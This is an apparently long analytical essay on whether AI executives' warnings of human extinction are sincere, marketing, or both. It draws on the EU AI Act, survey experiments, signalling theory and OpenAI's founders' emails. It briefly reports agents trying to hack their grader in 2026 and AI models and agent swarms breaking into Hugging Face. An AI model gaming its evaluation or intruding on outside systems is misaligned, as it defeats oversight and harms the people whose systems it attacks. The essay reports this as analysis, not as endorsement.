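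Sacks and Amodei had the same argument again in August 2026. In *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, Kahn (2026) reports that Amodei answered criticism from the investor Gavin Baker by writing on X that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and favor smaller ones. Amodei also conceded that AI tends to concentrate economic power because of the computing it requires. Sacks responded that a regulatory agency would create long queues of models waiting for approval, like the queues at the offices where Americans get their driver's licenses.

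Kahn mostly sided with Amodei. He observed that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them, though he admitted that big chains probably find the rules easier to follow. The comparison is somewhat weak, because opening a restaurant does not require raising several billion dollars, but it does show that regulation need not end in monopoly.

### Tobacco and the AI Act

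Kayser-Bril (2026) uses history to make the opposite charge in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, an essay for the European research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. The essay begins in December 1953 at the Plaza Hotel in New York, where cigarette executives met because they feared that scientific findings would lead the government to curb smoking. They chose to call for more research instead of fighting the findings directly, and other industries copied them. Meta and YouTube were still using this defense in 2026, when their experts told a court that the evidence was too weak to blame their products for addiction.

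Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives are doing something new when they volunteer that their product could end civilization, and that this draws attention away from the damage the product is already doing. Even the nuclear industry, which had real catastrophes to worry about, always played down the danger.

Kayser-Bril is right that this is unusual, but one would also expect unusual behavior from executives who were honestly frightened. His main evidence from 2023 is the pause letter, which Musk and other executives signed without pausing their own work. It proves little about the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who hadn't signed. Kayser-Bril himself thinks it more likely that the executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it than that they conspired.

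Kayser-Bril's most important claim concerns the European Union's AI Act. Before 2023, he says, official lists of AI risks covered proven problems and never mentioned the collapse of society. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement in a speech, then praised the "voluntary rules" that AI companies had designed in the United States. A few months later, he says, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

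The Act's history supports only part of this. The Commission proposed it in April 2021 as a law about uses of AI. It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and put strict conditions on others, such as software that sorts job applicants. The proposal placed no specific duties on the makers of general-purpose models. Members of the European Parliament drafted such duties in the spring of 2023, before the extinction statement came out, so the success of ChatGPT probably explains them better than the executives' warnings do.

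The final text, which negotiators agreed in December 2023, kept binding duties for those makers. Developers of the most powerful models must test them and report serious incidents. The law also kept its conditions on hiring software and added a ban that was not in the 2021 proposal, on emotion-recognition software in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medicine and safety. If anyone was using warnings of extinction to keep lawmakers away from present harms, the tactic worked poorly here.

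France, Germany and Italy did try to weaken the law that autumn. They wanted the makers of general-purpose models to follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules, partly to protect European start-ups such as Mistral. They were making Ng's argument, not Altman's, and they lost on the main point. Negotiators also added the kind of loophole Kayser-Bril has reason to dislike, which lets companies argue that a system in a sensitive field is not high-risk.

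The Commission's clearest retreat came in November 2025, two years after the speech, when it proposed to delay the rules on high-risk uses by more than a year. It cited late technical standards and the burden on business. European protections against present harms have suffered, but concern about competitiveness explains this better than fear of extinction does.

The United States fits the distraction account even less well. The voluntary commitments of July 2023 seem to fit it, but three months later President Biden issued an executive order that covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as the most powerful models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The next month Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, he also suggested that AI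 companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors. The officials who dropped the rules thought the warnings were overblown, so the warnings can hardly have distracted them.

### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Much of the distraction argument's influence comes from a 2023 editorial in Nature, which the AI Now Institute excerpts. The editorial says that the prospect of an all-powerful machine encourages nations to compete and investors to spend, and "weakens arguments for regulating the industry." It adds that this prospect also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Amba Kak, who directs the institute, said that industry leaders' letters were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert."

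Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, put the argument into formal steps. Their first premise is that talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets tech executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while they argue for self-regulation.
- It leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks.
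- It leads politicians to aim legislation at possible future AI.

The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today. If both premises are true, so is the conclusion that the talk distracts from those harms.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that investment in generative AI rose steeply, but find no evidence that warnings caused the rise. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, because it could have both attracted investors and alarmed the public. More investment could also pay for work on present harms. Their reply is fair, since critics usually just assert that warnings attract investment, but a lack of evidence doesn't show that warnings had no effect.

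On the second effect, Swoboda and colleagues answer that executives are prominent because they are rich and powerful, and that executives dominated debates over tobacco and energy while playing the risks down. Academics and politicians also signed the extinction statement. Swoboda and colleagues grant that executives who lobby for self-regulation could distract from present harms, but they see this as ordinary corporate behavior that the warnings didn't cause.

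Their treatment of company messaging is thinner. They cite Google's decision in 2024 to take its image generator offline because it produced historically inaccurate and biased pictures, and a complaint by OpenAI employees that the company used restrictive agreements to stop them reporting safety risks. The Google case shows that a company will respond to an embarrassing present harm. The OpenAI complaint concerns what employees could tell regulators, and a company can silence its staff about risks while its chief executive discusses extinction on television. A better objection is that using talk of doom as a distraction would be risky, since frightened lawmakers might regulate more. Ng and LeCun would reply that the companies want more regulation.

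For the fourth effect, they point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. The example is now out of date, because Newsom signed SB 53, a bill on catastrophic risk, in September 2025. But that doesn't show that California did less about deepfakes.

Swoboda and colleagues also reject the second premise, because attention isn't always zero-sum and worry about one AI risk can spread to others. They cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald that found steady or growing interest in AI ethics, judging by web searches and continued funding for organizations that work on it. This shows that present harms still got attention. But interest might have grown faster without the talk of extinction, so the analysis doesn't rule out distraction. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real. For instance, removing bias from training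 data might do nothing to prevent a takeover.

Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter. Anyone who discounts LeCun's views because of his ties to Meta should discount this paper a little too. Its logic is easy to check regardless of who wrote it, but its choice of examples deserves more suspicion, since most of them favor one side.

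### What alarming headlines did to readers

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the argument in three online experiments in the first half of 2024. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the results from 10,800 participants. The first experiment had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

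Each participant in the main treatment groups saw five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about AI as a catastrophic threat, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and another about benefits. A control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that tone would not vary between groups. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing and, in the later experiments, how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how great their impact would be.

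The catastrophe headlines frightened people somewhat, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The results, compared with the control group, were as follows:

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
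|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first) | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant (second) | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline (second) | +0.11, not significant |

"Significant" here means significant after correcting for the large number of hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested. Only the fall of 0.42 points looks like distraction, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold after the correction (P = 0.051). It did not recur in the larger third experiment, but that experiment had no British participants, so nobody has repeated the test in Britain. People in every group of the third experiment, including those who had just read about catastrophe, thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

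The paper's title slightly overstates its finding, which is that there was no consistent evidence of distraction. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The paper is still good evidence against the simplest form of the argument, that people who read about killer AI stop caring about biased AI.

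Most critics were concerned about the priorities of institutions, which could shift even if every voter's worries stayed the same. A survey participant can give two dangers nine points each, but institutions have to choose. A legislative committee can hold only so many hearings, and Ng warned the Senate that its leaders had "limited bandwidth" for AI. A foundation that gives a million dollars to research on runaway AI can't give the same million to people who check hiring software for bias. Newspaper editors have only one front page, and extinction makes a better headline than a flawed credit score.

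Institutions can also resist such warnings. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the UK House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. A big enough fear can also increase the total budget for AI oversight instead of taking money from work on present harms. For example, a government that sets up an AI agency because of bioweapons could then have staff who can also examine hiring software. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would need to count hearings, bills, grants and news stories on present harms, and compare the totals in places where executives' warnings got a lot of attention with those in places where they got little.

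Even that might miss the AI Now Institute's main concern, which is the power of the companies. The Institute objects both to debates about hypothetical worlds and to debates about whether one AI product or another is good or bad, because both leave out that power. Hoes and Gilardi's participants worried most about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Lawmakers could give all of these harms their full attention without asking whether a few companies should control the technology.

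## The argument that the warnings are sincere, and that sincere warnings can still sell

In late 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely collected what the leaders of the largest technology companies had said about the risk of human extinction from AI. Most had dismissed the idea or avoided it. If such warnings were good for the AI business, one would expect most people who profit from AI to give them, so Lovely concluded that the founders who did warn of extinction were probably sincere.

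Lovely has a small interest in the question, since he writes about AI risk for a living. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) discusses his book *Obsolete*, about the industry's race to replace human workers. But most of his evidence is public quotations, which anyone can check.

### Who warned and who didn't

At the time, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, and all nine had beaten the wider US stock market since ChatGPT came out. Nvidia's value had risen from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in two years. Yet Musk was the only current head of a technology giant who had said outright that AI threatened humanity's existence. The other warnings came mostly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which specialize in developing AI.

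Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, weeks after his chief technology officer had signed the extinction statement. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016. Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. Andy Jassy of Amazon told shareholders that the benefits would be astounding and did not mention extinction. Sundar Pichai of Google came closest to a warning when he told CBS that humanity might lose control of the technology, although the broadcaster took him to mean fake images and disinformation.

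Two years later the split is less clear. Huang has become more dismissive. In September 2026 he said there was a "0% chance" of the world ending by 2030 and that those predicting it "must be doing it for ulterior reasons," though he added that he didn't know what their motives were (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). He also claimed that they wanted relief from existing laws, not new ones. That is hard to reconcile with *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026), which reports that Amodei was calling for government regulation and OpenAI for mandatory national safety requirements. Huang may be right about antitrust law, which could hinder the cooperation between competitors that Amodei wants.

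Amazon's leaders haven't changed their position much either. Jassy said in an October podcast that people should worry less about outlandish scenarios such as AI destroying humanity and more about cybersecurity, according to Huxiu's *亚马逊CEO 深度访谈* (2026), a Chinese summary of the interview. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, predicted in June that AI would cause labor shortages, according to The Business Times' *AI will lead to labour shortages, Amazon founder Bezos says* (2026). Amazon did call for rigorous testing in September, but Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Calls for AI Safeguards Without a Slowdown. Can AWS Benefit?* reports that it didn't want anyone to slow down.

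Nadella has changed his position more than the others. Two days after Amodei's September essay, IANS's *AI not worth pursuing unless it helps humanity* (2026) reported that he supported "deliberate pacing" and outside evaluators working inside AI companies. He did not predict extinction, and the same post included Microsoft's pitch that businesses should avoid depending on a single AI provider. At Google, Demis Hassabis said of Amodei's plan that the "direction is correct," according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). This was a smaller change, since Hassabis had signed the 2023 statement.

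At Meta, Zuckerberg declined to join the calls for a slowdown. He argued in a post on X (Zuckerberg, 2026) that every lab already has good reason to make its models safe, because customers won't use agents that disobey them and courts can make a lab pay for harm. But in November his chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of AI that improves itself without constraint. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, reports that Wang wrote this after a researcher at Anthropic announced that Claude had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. If Wang's warning was an advertisement, it promoted a competitor's product. Musk had agreed with Amodei in September, but he boasted about SpaceX's plans for superintelligence on the same Sunday.

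Lovely's finding still roughly holds for extinction, but no longer for the milder claim that the industry may need to pace itself, which Microsoft's chief executive now accepts.

### Whether the split shows sincerity

Lovely's inference works only if all these companies have similar reasons to talk about extinction, and they don't. Amazon has a vast retail business, and Apple sells phones. A chief executive who announced that one division might kill everyone would alarm shoppers and regulators who had never thought about that division. Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* describes how Zuckerberg tried to get Musk to tone down his warnings in 2014, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm with AI. A young company that needs billions of dollars before it has much revenue has less to lose from alarm, and it has to persuade investors that the usual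 ways of valuing a business don't apply to it yet. A cynic who thinks that extinction talk is a start-up's tactic would therefore have predicted much the same split.

Jassy's lack of alarm proves little, because companies can also profit from warnings that others give. If fear brings money to the AI labs, they spend much of it on Nvidia's chips and Amazon's data centers, and neither supplier has to frighten its own customers. Amazon has also invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

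Huang's conduct is better evidence for Lovely's argument. If Huang thought the warnings were bringing in business, he could have kept quiet and profited, but he went on television to attack them. He evidently fears a slowdown more than he values the publicity.

China offers a rough test of the start-up explanation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter essay comparing China and the United States, finds that the leaders of American frontier labs have been writing essays about AI's dangers since 2024 and that their Chinese counterparts have not. Chinese start-ups need capital too, so if that need led founders to write such essays, some Chinese founders should have written them. The comparison is imperfect because Chinese founders also have to consider their government before warning of catastrophe. Many Chinese labs also publish their models' weights, and Martindale (2026), in *AI leaders clash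 over safety fears*, notes that supporters of open-weights models are far less keen on a slowdown.

The start-up explanation also implies that a company's warnings should soften as it grows. The State of AI, a commentary on the labs' branding, argues that danger appeals to people who want to feel like early adopters but puts off a procurement officer, whose job is "to not get fired for choosing a reckless vendor." Altman's public statements did become more optimistic as OpenAI grew, but Amodei's became more alarming, even though he had many corporate customers to reassure by September 2026.

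### Warnings from people with nothing to sell

Yoshua Bengio stayed in academia when many leading AI researchers went to work for technology companies, and in 2023 he became one of the most prominent people warning that AI could cause human extinction. He doesn't owe his standing to the warnings, because he had already made his name through decades of work on neural networks.

His agreement with Altman and Amodei shows that a well-informed person can reach the same conclusion without a product to promote, though it doesn't prove that the two executives are sincere. A sales motive isn't needed to explain why an executive would give such a warning, but the executive may still have one.

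People with no product to sell can still have a stake in the warnings. Bengio founded a nonprofit in 2025 to build safer AI, and it has to raise money from donors who share his concern. Vinsel's complaint about researchers who attach themselves to well-funded fears could apply to Bengio, although with his reputation he could surely have earned much more at an AI company.

Not everyone who resigns from an AI company leaves the industry. Fortune (2026) compares Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic with earlier ones, including Geoffrey Hinton's from Google in 2023 and those of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike from OpenAI in 2024. Sutskever soon founded another AI start-up and Leike joined Anthropic, but Coxon, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, decided to leave the industry. He had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he wrote in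 his resignation thread, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), that the fear inside these companies "is not a marketing stunt."

### Why most companies keep quiet about danger

Another argument for sincerity is that companies with dangerous products usually say as little about the danger as they can, as cigarette makers did. The economics writer Noah Smith (2026) parodies AI executives for doing the opposite. In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, he imagines a salesman for the Cursed Microwave, which cooks perfectly but also paralyzes the whole family, who can then live on welfare. The salesman adds that there is a 2 to 25 percent chance of something worse. The parody suggests that if AI executives are trying to advertise, they are remarkably bad at it.

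In a passage quoted in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, the tech journalist Brian Merchant writes that scaring off customers "isn't a concern when what you're selling is the fearsome power" of the service. The State of AI likewise points out that a controlled amount of danger helps sell spirits, motorcycles and energy drinks. But motorcyclists choose their risk, whereas AI developers warn that their technology could kill everyone, including people who don't use it.

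Burglar alarms are a closer comparison. A company that sells them benefits from talking about burglars, because fear of burglary creates demand for alarms. Huamani notes that Anthropic has long presented itself as the most responsible of the leading AI companies. A company that presents itself this way can warn about AI in general while implying that its own AI is the safe choice. This makes Anthropic's warnings look less commercially foolish than Smith's microwave comparison suggests. It explains less about Musk's warnings, because he is not known for marketing his products as the cautious choice.

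A company can also sell safety without mentioning extinction, which is an odd subject to raise with customers who want reassurance. Zuckerberg says in the same post that trust and alignment are becoming the capabilities that set AI agents apart, and he is proud that Meta delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security.

### Costly signals

An insincere person can say the same words as a sincere one just as easily, so observers look for acts that an insincere person wouldn't find worthwhile. Economists call such an act a costly signal. Michael Spence developed the idea in 1973 using the example of education. Employers can treat a degree as evidence of ability, even if the applicant learned nothing useful, as long as less able people would find the degree too hard to be worth getting.

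To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the chief executives of two AI companies warn of catastrophe, and each would gain $300 million in business if people believed the warning. Each could convince people by pausing development for three months. One executive is sincere and values the extra safety from the pause at $400 million. The other sees no danger and so values it at nothing.

- If the pause costs $500 million, the sincere executive comes out $200 million ahead and the insincere one loses $200 million. Only the sincere one pauses, and observers can tell them apart.
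- If it costs $100 million, both pause, and observers learn nothing.
- If it costs $900 million, neither pauses. The sincere executive looks like a fraud but isn't one.

In this example, the pause works as a signal only if it costs between $300 million and $700 million. A frontier developer that doesn't completely stop work may therefore be insincere, or it may be sincere but find stopping too expensive. It may also think, as Anthropic does, that stopping unilaterally would achieve little.

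A developer risks little by signing a one-sentence statement. Amodei's offer to outside evaluators is riskier. Huamani reports that they would have offices, access badges and company laptops, and OpenAI has made the same commitment. Evaluators with that much access could find something embarrassing, which an insincere company would rather avoid. But the company gives up little revenue if it still decides what to release.

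A company would send a better signal by holding back a finished model while its competitors sell theirs, or by giving an outside body the power to block its launches. The signal would be stronger if the company had no other reason to do so. Meta's delay of Muse was probably expensive, but its chief executive doesn't warn of extinction and may simply have wanted a product that was ready to sell.

How strongly a person's resignation signals sincerity depends on what they give up and what they get in return. According to Fortune, there was no public backlash against AI for Hinton to draw on when he left Google. By September 2026 there was, and Coxon's post drew 24 million views. Such attention is a reward, and the greater the reward for resigning, the weaker the same sacrifice is as evidence of sincerity. It is still fairly good evidence in Coxon's case, because someone who can train frontier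 models gives up a great deal of money by leaving the industry.

### Alarm and advertising together

In denying that the fear is a marketing stunt, Coxon assumes that it must be either sincere or marketing. Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, replied a month later that warnings can be "both alarmist and advertising." He thinks the danger and the rewards of a trillion-dollar share sale may both be real.

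He argues that AI is hugely expensive and much of its business model is still speculative, so investors are betting on a future in which people use it for nearly everything. People will agree to that, he says, only if they think the technology is extraordinarily good, and nothing sounds more powerful than one that could kill us all. He concludes that Coxon's and Amodei's warnings are part of the sale, "intentional or not."

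Those last three words separate Serazio's view from the usual charge. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* describes the executives' early warnings as a sales tactic as much as an earnest prediction, which implies planning that Serazio's argument doesn't require. Coxon had just quit and was accusing Anthropic of gambling with people's lives. If readers came away thinking that Claude must be astonishingly capable, he had advertised it without meaning to.

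Serazio sets motive aside, so his argument depends on whether the warnings do sell, and his essay offers less support for that claim. He opens with the pause letter of March 2023 and notes that hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed. The warnings didn't frighten investors away, but investors may have invested because of ChatGPT. People also probably don't need to find a technology awe-inspiring before they adopt it. Spreadsheets became standard in offices without seeming dangerous, and the AI commercials that Serazio has studied promote efficiency and empowerment.

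### How honest alarm could become prominent

Serazio says little about why an industry that profits from alarm would have so many honestly alarmed people at the top. One possible explanation is that investors, recruits and reporters favor alarmed founders when they choose whom to back, join or quote, which could happen without anyone lying.

Imagine 100 people who want to found AI companies. Twenty of them think AI will become powerful enough to transform the economy and perhaps to destroy humanity, while the other 80 expect a useful kind of software. Investors look for enormous markets, so in each funding round they back half of the first group and a tenth of the second. After two rounds, five founders from the first group are left and, on average, fewer than one from the second. Believers in transformative AI have gone from 20 percent of the founders to about 86 percent, although nobody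 has changed their mind or exaggerated anything. (The numbers are invented, but any large difference in the rate of backing has a similar effect.)

Recruits and reporters can strengthen the effect, because what attracts them, according to the advertising argument, attracts them just as much when founders mean what they say.

Investors in this example are choosing founders who expect AI to be huge, not founders who expect it to be dangerous. A founder who expects AI to create trillions of dollars in value with no risk should appeal to them at least as much. But the two beliefs often have the same source. West Coast Stat Views' *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* (2026) describes the doomsters as an outgrowth of techno-optimism, whose followers care less about whether the change is wonderful or catastrophic "as long as it's big and soon." Someone who believes that AI will outthink every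 scientist will find it hard not to wonder whether it could also do harm.

Selection would also explain the split that Lovely found. The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic chose to build general-purpose AI and had to convince investors that it was possible. Jassy rose by building Amazon's cloud business and wasn't chosen for his views on superintelligence. The heads of large companies may be as sincere as the founders of small ones.

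If this explanation is right, an outsider can learn less than it seems from the number of AI founders who are worried, because people who disagreed were less likely to become prominent founders. Bengio's opinion has little or none of this problem, because other scientists judged his work on neural networks, not his forecasts.

### What each view predicts

The disagreement is now among three views, and each predicts a combination of facts that the other two don't.

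| View | Are the executives who warn also worried in private? | Do the warnings raise demand or investment? | What do they do if warning starts to cost more than it earns? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warnings are calculated marketing | No | Yes, or the executives expect them to | They stop |
| The warnings are sincere and don't sell | Yes | No, and they may drive customers away | They continue |
| The warnings are sincere and also sell | Yes | Yes | They continue, but investors and reporters may turn to other people |

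The same row of the table needn't fit everyone, since Altman could be calculating while Amodei is sincere. The timing of a warning is less useful for telling the views apart than the table's three questions, because a company launching a more capable model may have a new danger to report as well as a new product to promote.

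## Whether executives believe what they say

An executive with AI to sell might talk about extinction whether or not he expected it. He would have had much less reason to fake that concern before there was a product, or in a message he thought would stay private. Many statements of both kinds are now public. The speakers published some themselves, and others came out because Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, later sued the company, accusing it of abandoning its founding mission.

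### Before there was a product

In his February 2015 blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman argued that a superhuman machine could wipe people out without being evil. It could do so while pursuing an unrelated goal, much as people kill bacteria by washing their hands without wishing them any harm. He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen than such a machine but less likely to kill everyone. Many people agreed that the machine would be very dangerous but assumed it was far off or would never come, which he called "sloppy, dangerous thinking." He had meant to write only about remedies but added this post because people who read his drafts needed convincing that there was a problem.

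Altman had no AI to sell at the time, though by June he had invested a little money in a company doing AI safety research, according to Galef (2015) in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*. Galef also reports that in President Obama's place, Altman would have committed "maybe $100 billion" to such research. In October 2016 he told the New Yorker that he kept guns, gold, antibiotics and gas masks in case of disasters, including an attack by AI.

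Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, discussed the danger even earlier, in his 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*. In a 2011 interview he ranked AI as the century's biggest risk, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. DeepMind was then a small start-up with no products on sale. It needed investors, but talking about extinction was an unusual way to attract them in 2011. When Google bought the company in 2014, the founders asked for an ethics board to oversee the technology, even though such a condition could make a sale harder.

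Dario Amodei's early record is more technical. In June 2016, when he worked at Google and Anthropic did not yet exist, he was a lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on how machine-learning systems go wrong. One of its five problems was reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing the task. The agents that tried to hack their grader in 2026 did much the same thing. So Amodei has worried about misbehaving AI for at least ten years. But he and his co-authors deliberately avoided extreme scenarios because they thought these made the discussion too speculative, so the paper is poor evidence that he already thought AI might kill everyone.

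### The founders' private emails

*OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation on the forum LessWrong, begins with an email that Altman sent Musk on May 25, 2015. Altman wrote that he had been "thinking a lot about whether it's possible to stop humanity from developing AI" and thought the answer was "almost definitely not." If it was coming anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first." He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI." Musk replied two hours later that this was "probably worth a conversation."

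The email was private, but it was also a pitch to Musk, who was very rich and had said publicly the year before that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He also distrusted Google's co-founder Larry Page, who, according to the New York Times, once called him a "specieist" for siding with humans against future machines. Anyone who wanted Musk's money in 2015 had a reason to sound worried about both AI and Google.

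On June 24 Altman followed up with what The Verge (2026) describes as a five-part plan. He wrote that safety "should be a first-class requirement." In the last part, he proposed holding back an open letter about regulation until the new lab was under way, then releasing it with a message that began "now that we are doing this." He may have meant what the letter said, but he was also planning when and how to look concerned. Of the early emails, this one comes closest to supporting the cynics.

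Ilya Sutskever, another founder, was franker about why OpenAI should be open. On January 2, 2016, Sutskever, who led the lab's research, wrote to Musk that sharing all its science was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes," and that it would make sense to become less open later. If the founders had also seen danger as a recruiting tool, one might expect a similar statement about it, but the archive doesn't contain one. Musk's lawyers had good reason to look for such a statement, since they were arguing that Altman and his colleagues had deceived Musk.

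The most persuasive email dates from September 20, 2017, when the founders were arguing about who should run a for-profit version of OpenAI. Sutskever and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, told Musk that the goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship." (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking.) ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes their complaint that Musk's terms could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI." Musk was the lab's biggest donor, and he left the board five months later. If Sutskever and Brockman had only wanted his money, they would probably not have told him they feared he would become a dictator.

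In that email, however, they feared that one person would control AGI, not that AGI would kill everyone. They clearly thought the technology would work. That July, Sutskever had written in an email OpenAI has since published that there was "reason to believe AGI can ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware." The emails are strong evidence that OpenAI's founders privately expected AI to become overwhelmingly powerful, years before they had a product that could benefit from the claim, but weaker evidence that they feared it would cause human extinction.

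In the same email, Brockman and Sutskever told Altman that they hadn't been able to "fully trust" his judgment and asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. They also complained that his stated reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed. They questioned his ambition and didn't accuse him of faking his fear of AI, but they knew him well and were still unsure what he wanted.

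Brockman's private diary also became evidence. Musk's lawyers quoted his entry for November 6, 2017 to show that the co-founders "secretly had other plans," and OpenAI replied in *The truth Elon left out*. The dispute is about whether OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, and a founder could have misled Musk about that while still being frightened of AI.

### Altman since ChatGPT

At a US Senate hearing on May 16, 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal read Altman's 2015 sentence aloud, suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and asked about his biggest nightmare. Altman talked about jobs. Gary Marcus, testifying beside him, pointed out that Altman still hadn't said what he feared most. Altman then said his worst fear was that the industry would do significant harm to the world, and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong." He did not mention extinction, but two weeks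 later he signed the statement warning of it.

By that November he was saying, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct," and predicting "the best world ever." In his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, the only specific downside he named was disruption to the labor market. He was alarmed again in 2026, when OpenAI slowed its work on Astra and he backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, but this was much milder than what he wrote in 2015.

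A cynic can explain all of this as self-interest. Fear helped Altman win over Musk and recruit researchers who shared it. Optimism suited a company that was courting big customers and wanted light regulation. Alarm became useful again once voters had turned against the industry and a competitor had taken the lead in calling for restraint.

But someone who was simply following the evidence might have said much the same. In 2015 Altman imagined a program that pursued a fixed goal, such as "survive and reproduce," by any means it could find. The language models OpenAI later built mostly did what people asked, so he had some reason to worry less. Then in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which was a good reason to worry again.

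One way to tell the two explanations apart is to check whether the speaker says what changed his mind. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) identifies the two developments since 2023 that Amodei says changed his: AI had begun to help build its successors, including at Anthropic, and a swarm of agents had attacked Hugging Face. Outsiders can check at least the second. Altman's 2024 essay gives no such explanation. He wrote about other things without arguing that the greatest threat to humanity's existence had receded.

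Amodei's public tone has also depended on his audience. In October 2024 he published a 14,000-word essay on how wonderful AI could make the world, partly because he had a reputation as a "doomer." An executive can shift emphasis to help his image without changing his beliefs, and Altman may have done so too. Altman probably believed what he wrote in 2015, but it is unclear from his later statements whether he still does.

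### How much a warning reveals

A rough calculation shows why early and private statements deserve more weight than public ones. Suppose that 100 of 200 AI executives are sincere and would warn of extinction only if they believed the risk was real. The other 100 don't believe it is but would warn of it anyway if they stood to gain. In public, 50 of the sincere executives give warnings, and the rest keep quiet for fear of sounding foolish or upsetting customers. If 30 of the insincere ones also warn in public, 50 of the 80 warnings are sincere. Hearing one should therefore raise an observer's confidence that the speaker is sincere from 50 percent to about 63 percent.

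Now suppose that 40 of the sincere executives expressed the fear privately before they had a product, and that only 5 of the insincere ones did. Learning that an executive made such a statement then raises the probability that the executive is sincere to 40 out of 45, or about 89 percent. The table adds two other cases. All the numbers are invented.

| What the executive does | Sincere executives who do it (of 100) | Insincere executives who do it (of 100) | Chance that an executive who does it is sincere |
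|---|---|---|---|
| Warns in public | 50 | 30 | 63% |
| Expresses the fear privately, before any product | 40 | 5 | 89% |
| Expresses it privately to a rich donor who shares it | 40 | 25 | 62% |
| Never warns in public | 50 | 70 | 42% |

Only the ratio between the two middle columns matters. If an insincere executive is as likely to warn as a sincere one, the warning is no evidence that the executive believes it. Altman's email to Musk is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears, because Musk wanted to hear such a warning. Legg's thesis is much closer to the second row.

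The last row shows that silence isn't strong evidence of disbelief. Larry Page may be an example. He reportedly thinks AI could replace humanity, but regards that as the next step in evolution and so sees no reason to raise the alarm.

If a public warning and an early private one were independent evidence, together they would raise an observer's confidence that the executive is sincere to about 93 percent. They probably aren't independent, because a person who enjoys making dramatic predictions will make them in private as well as in public, so the figure should be somewhat lower.

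### Jacob Coxon's resignation

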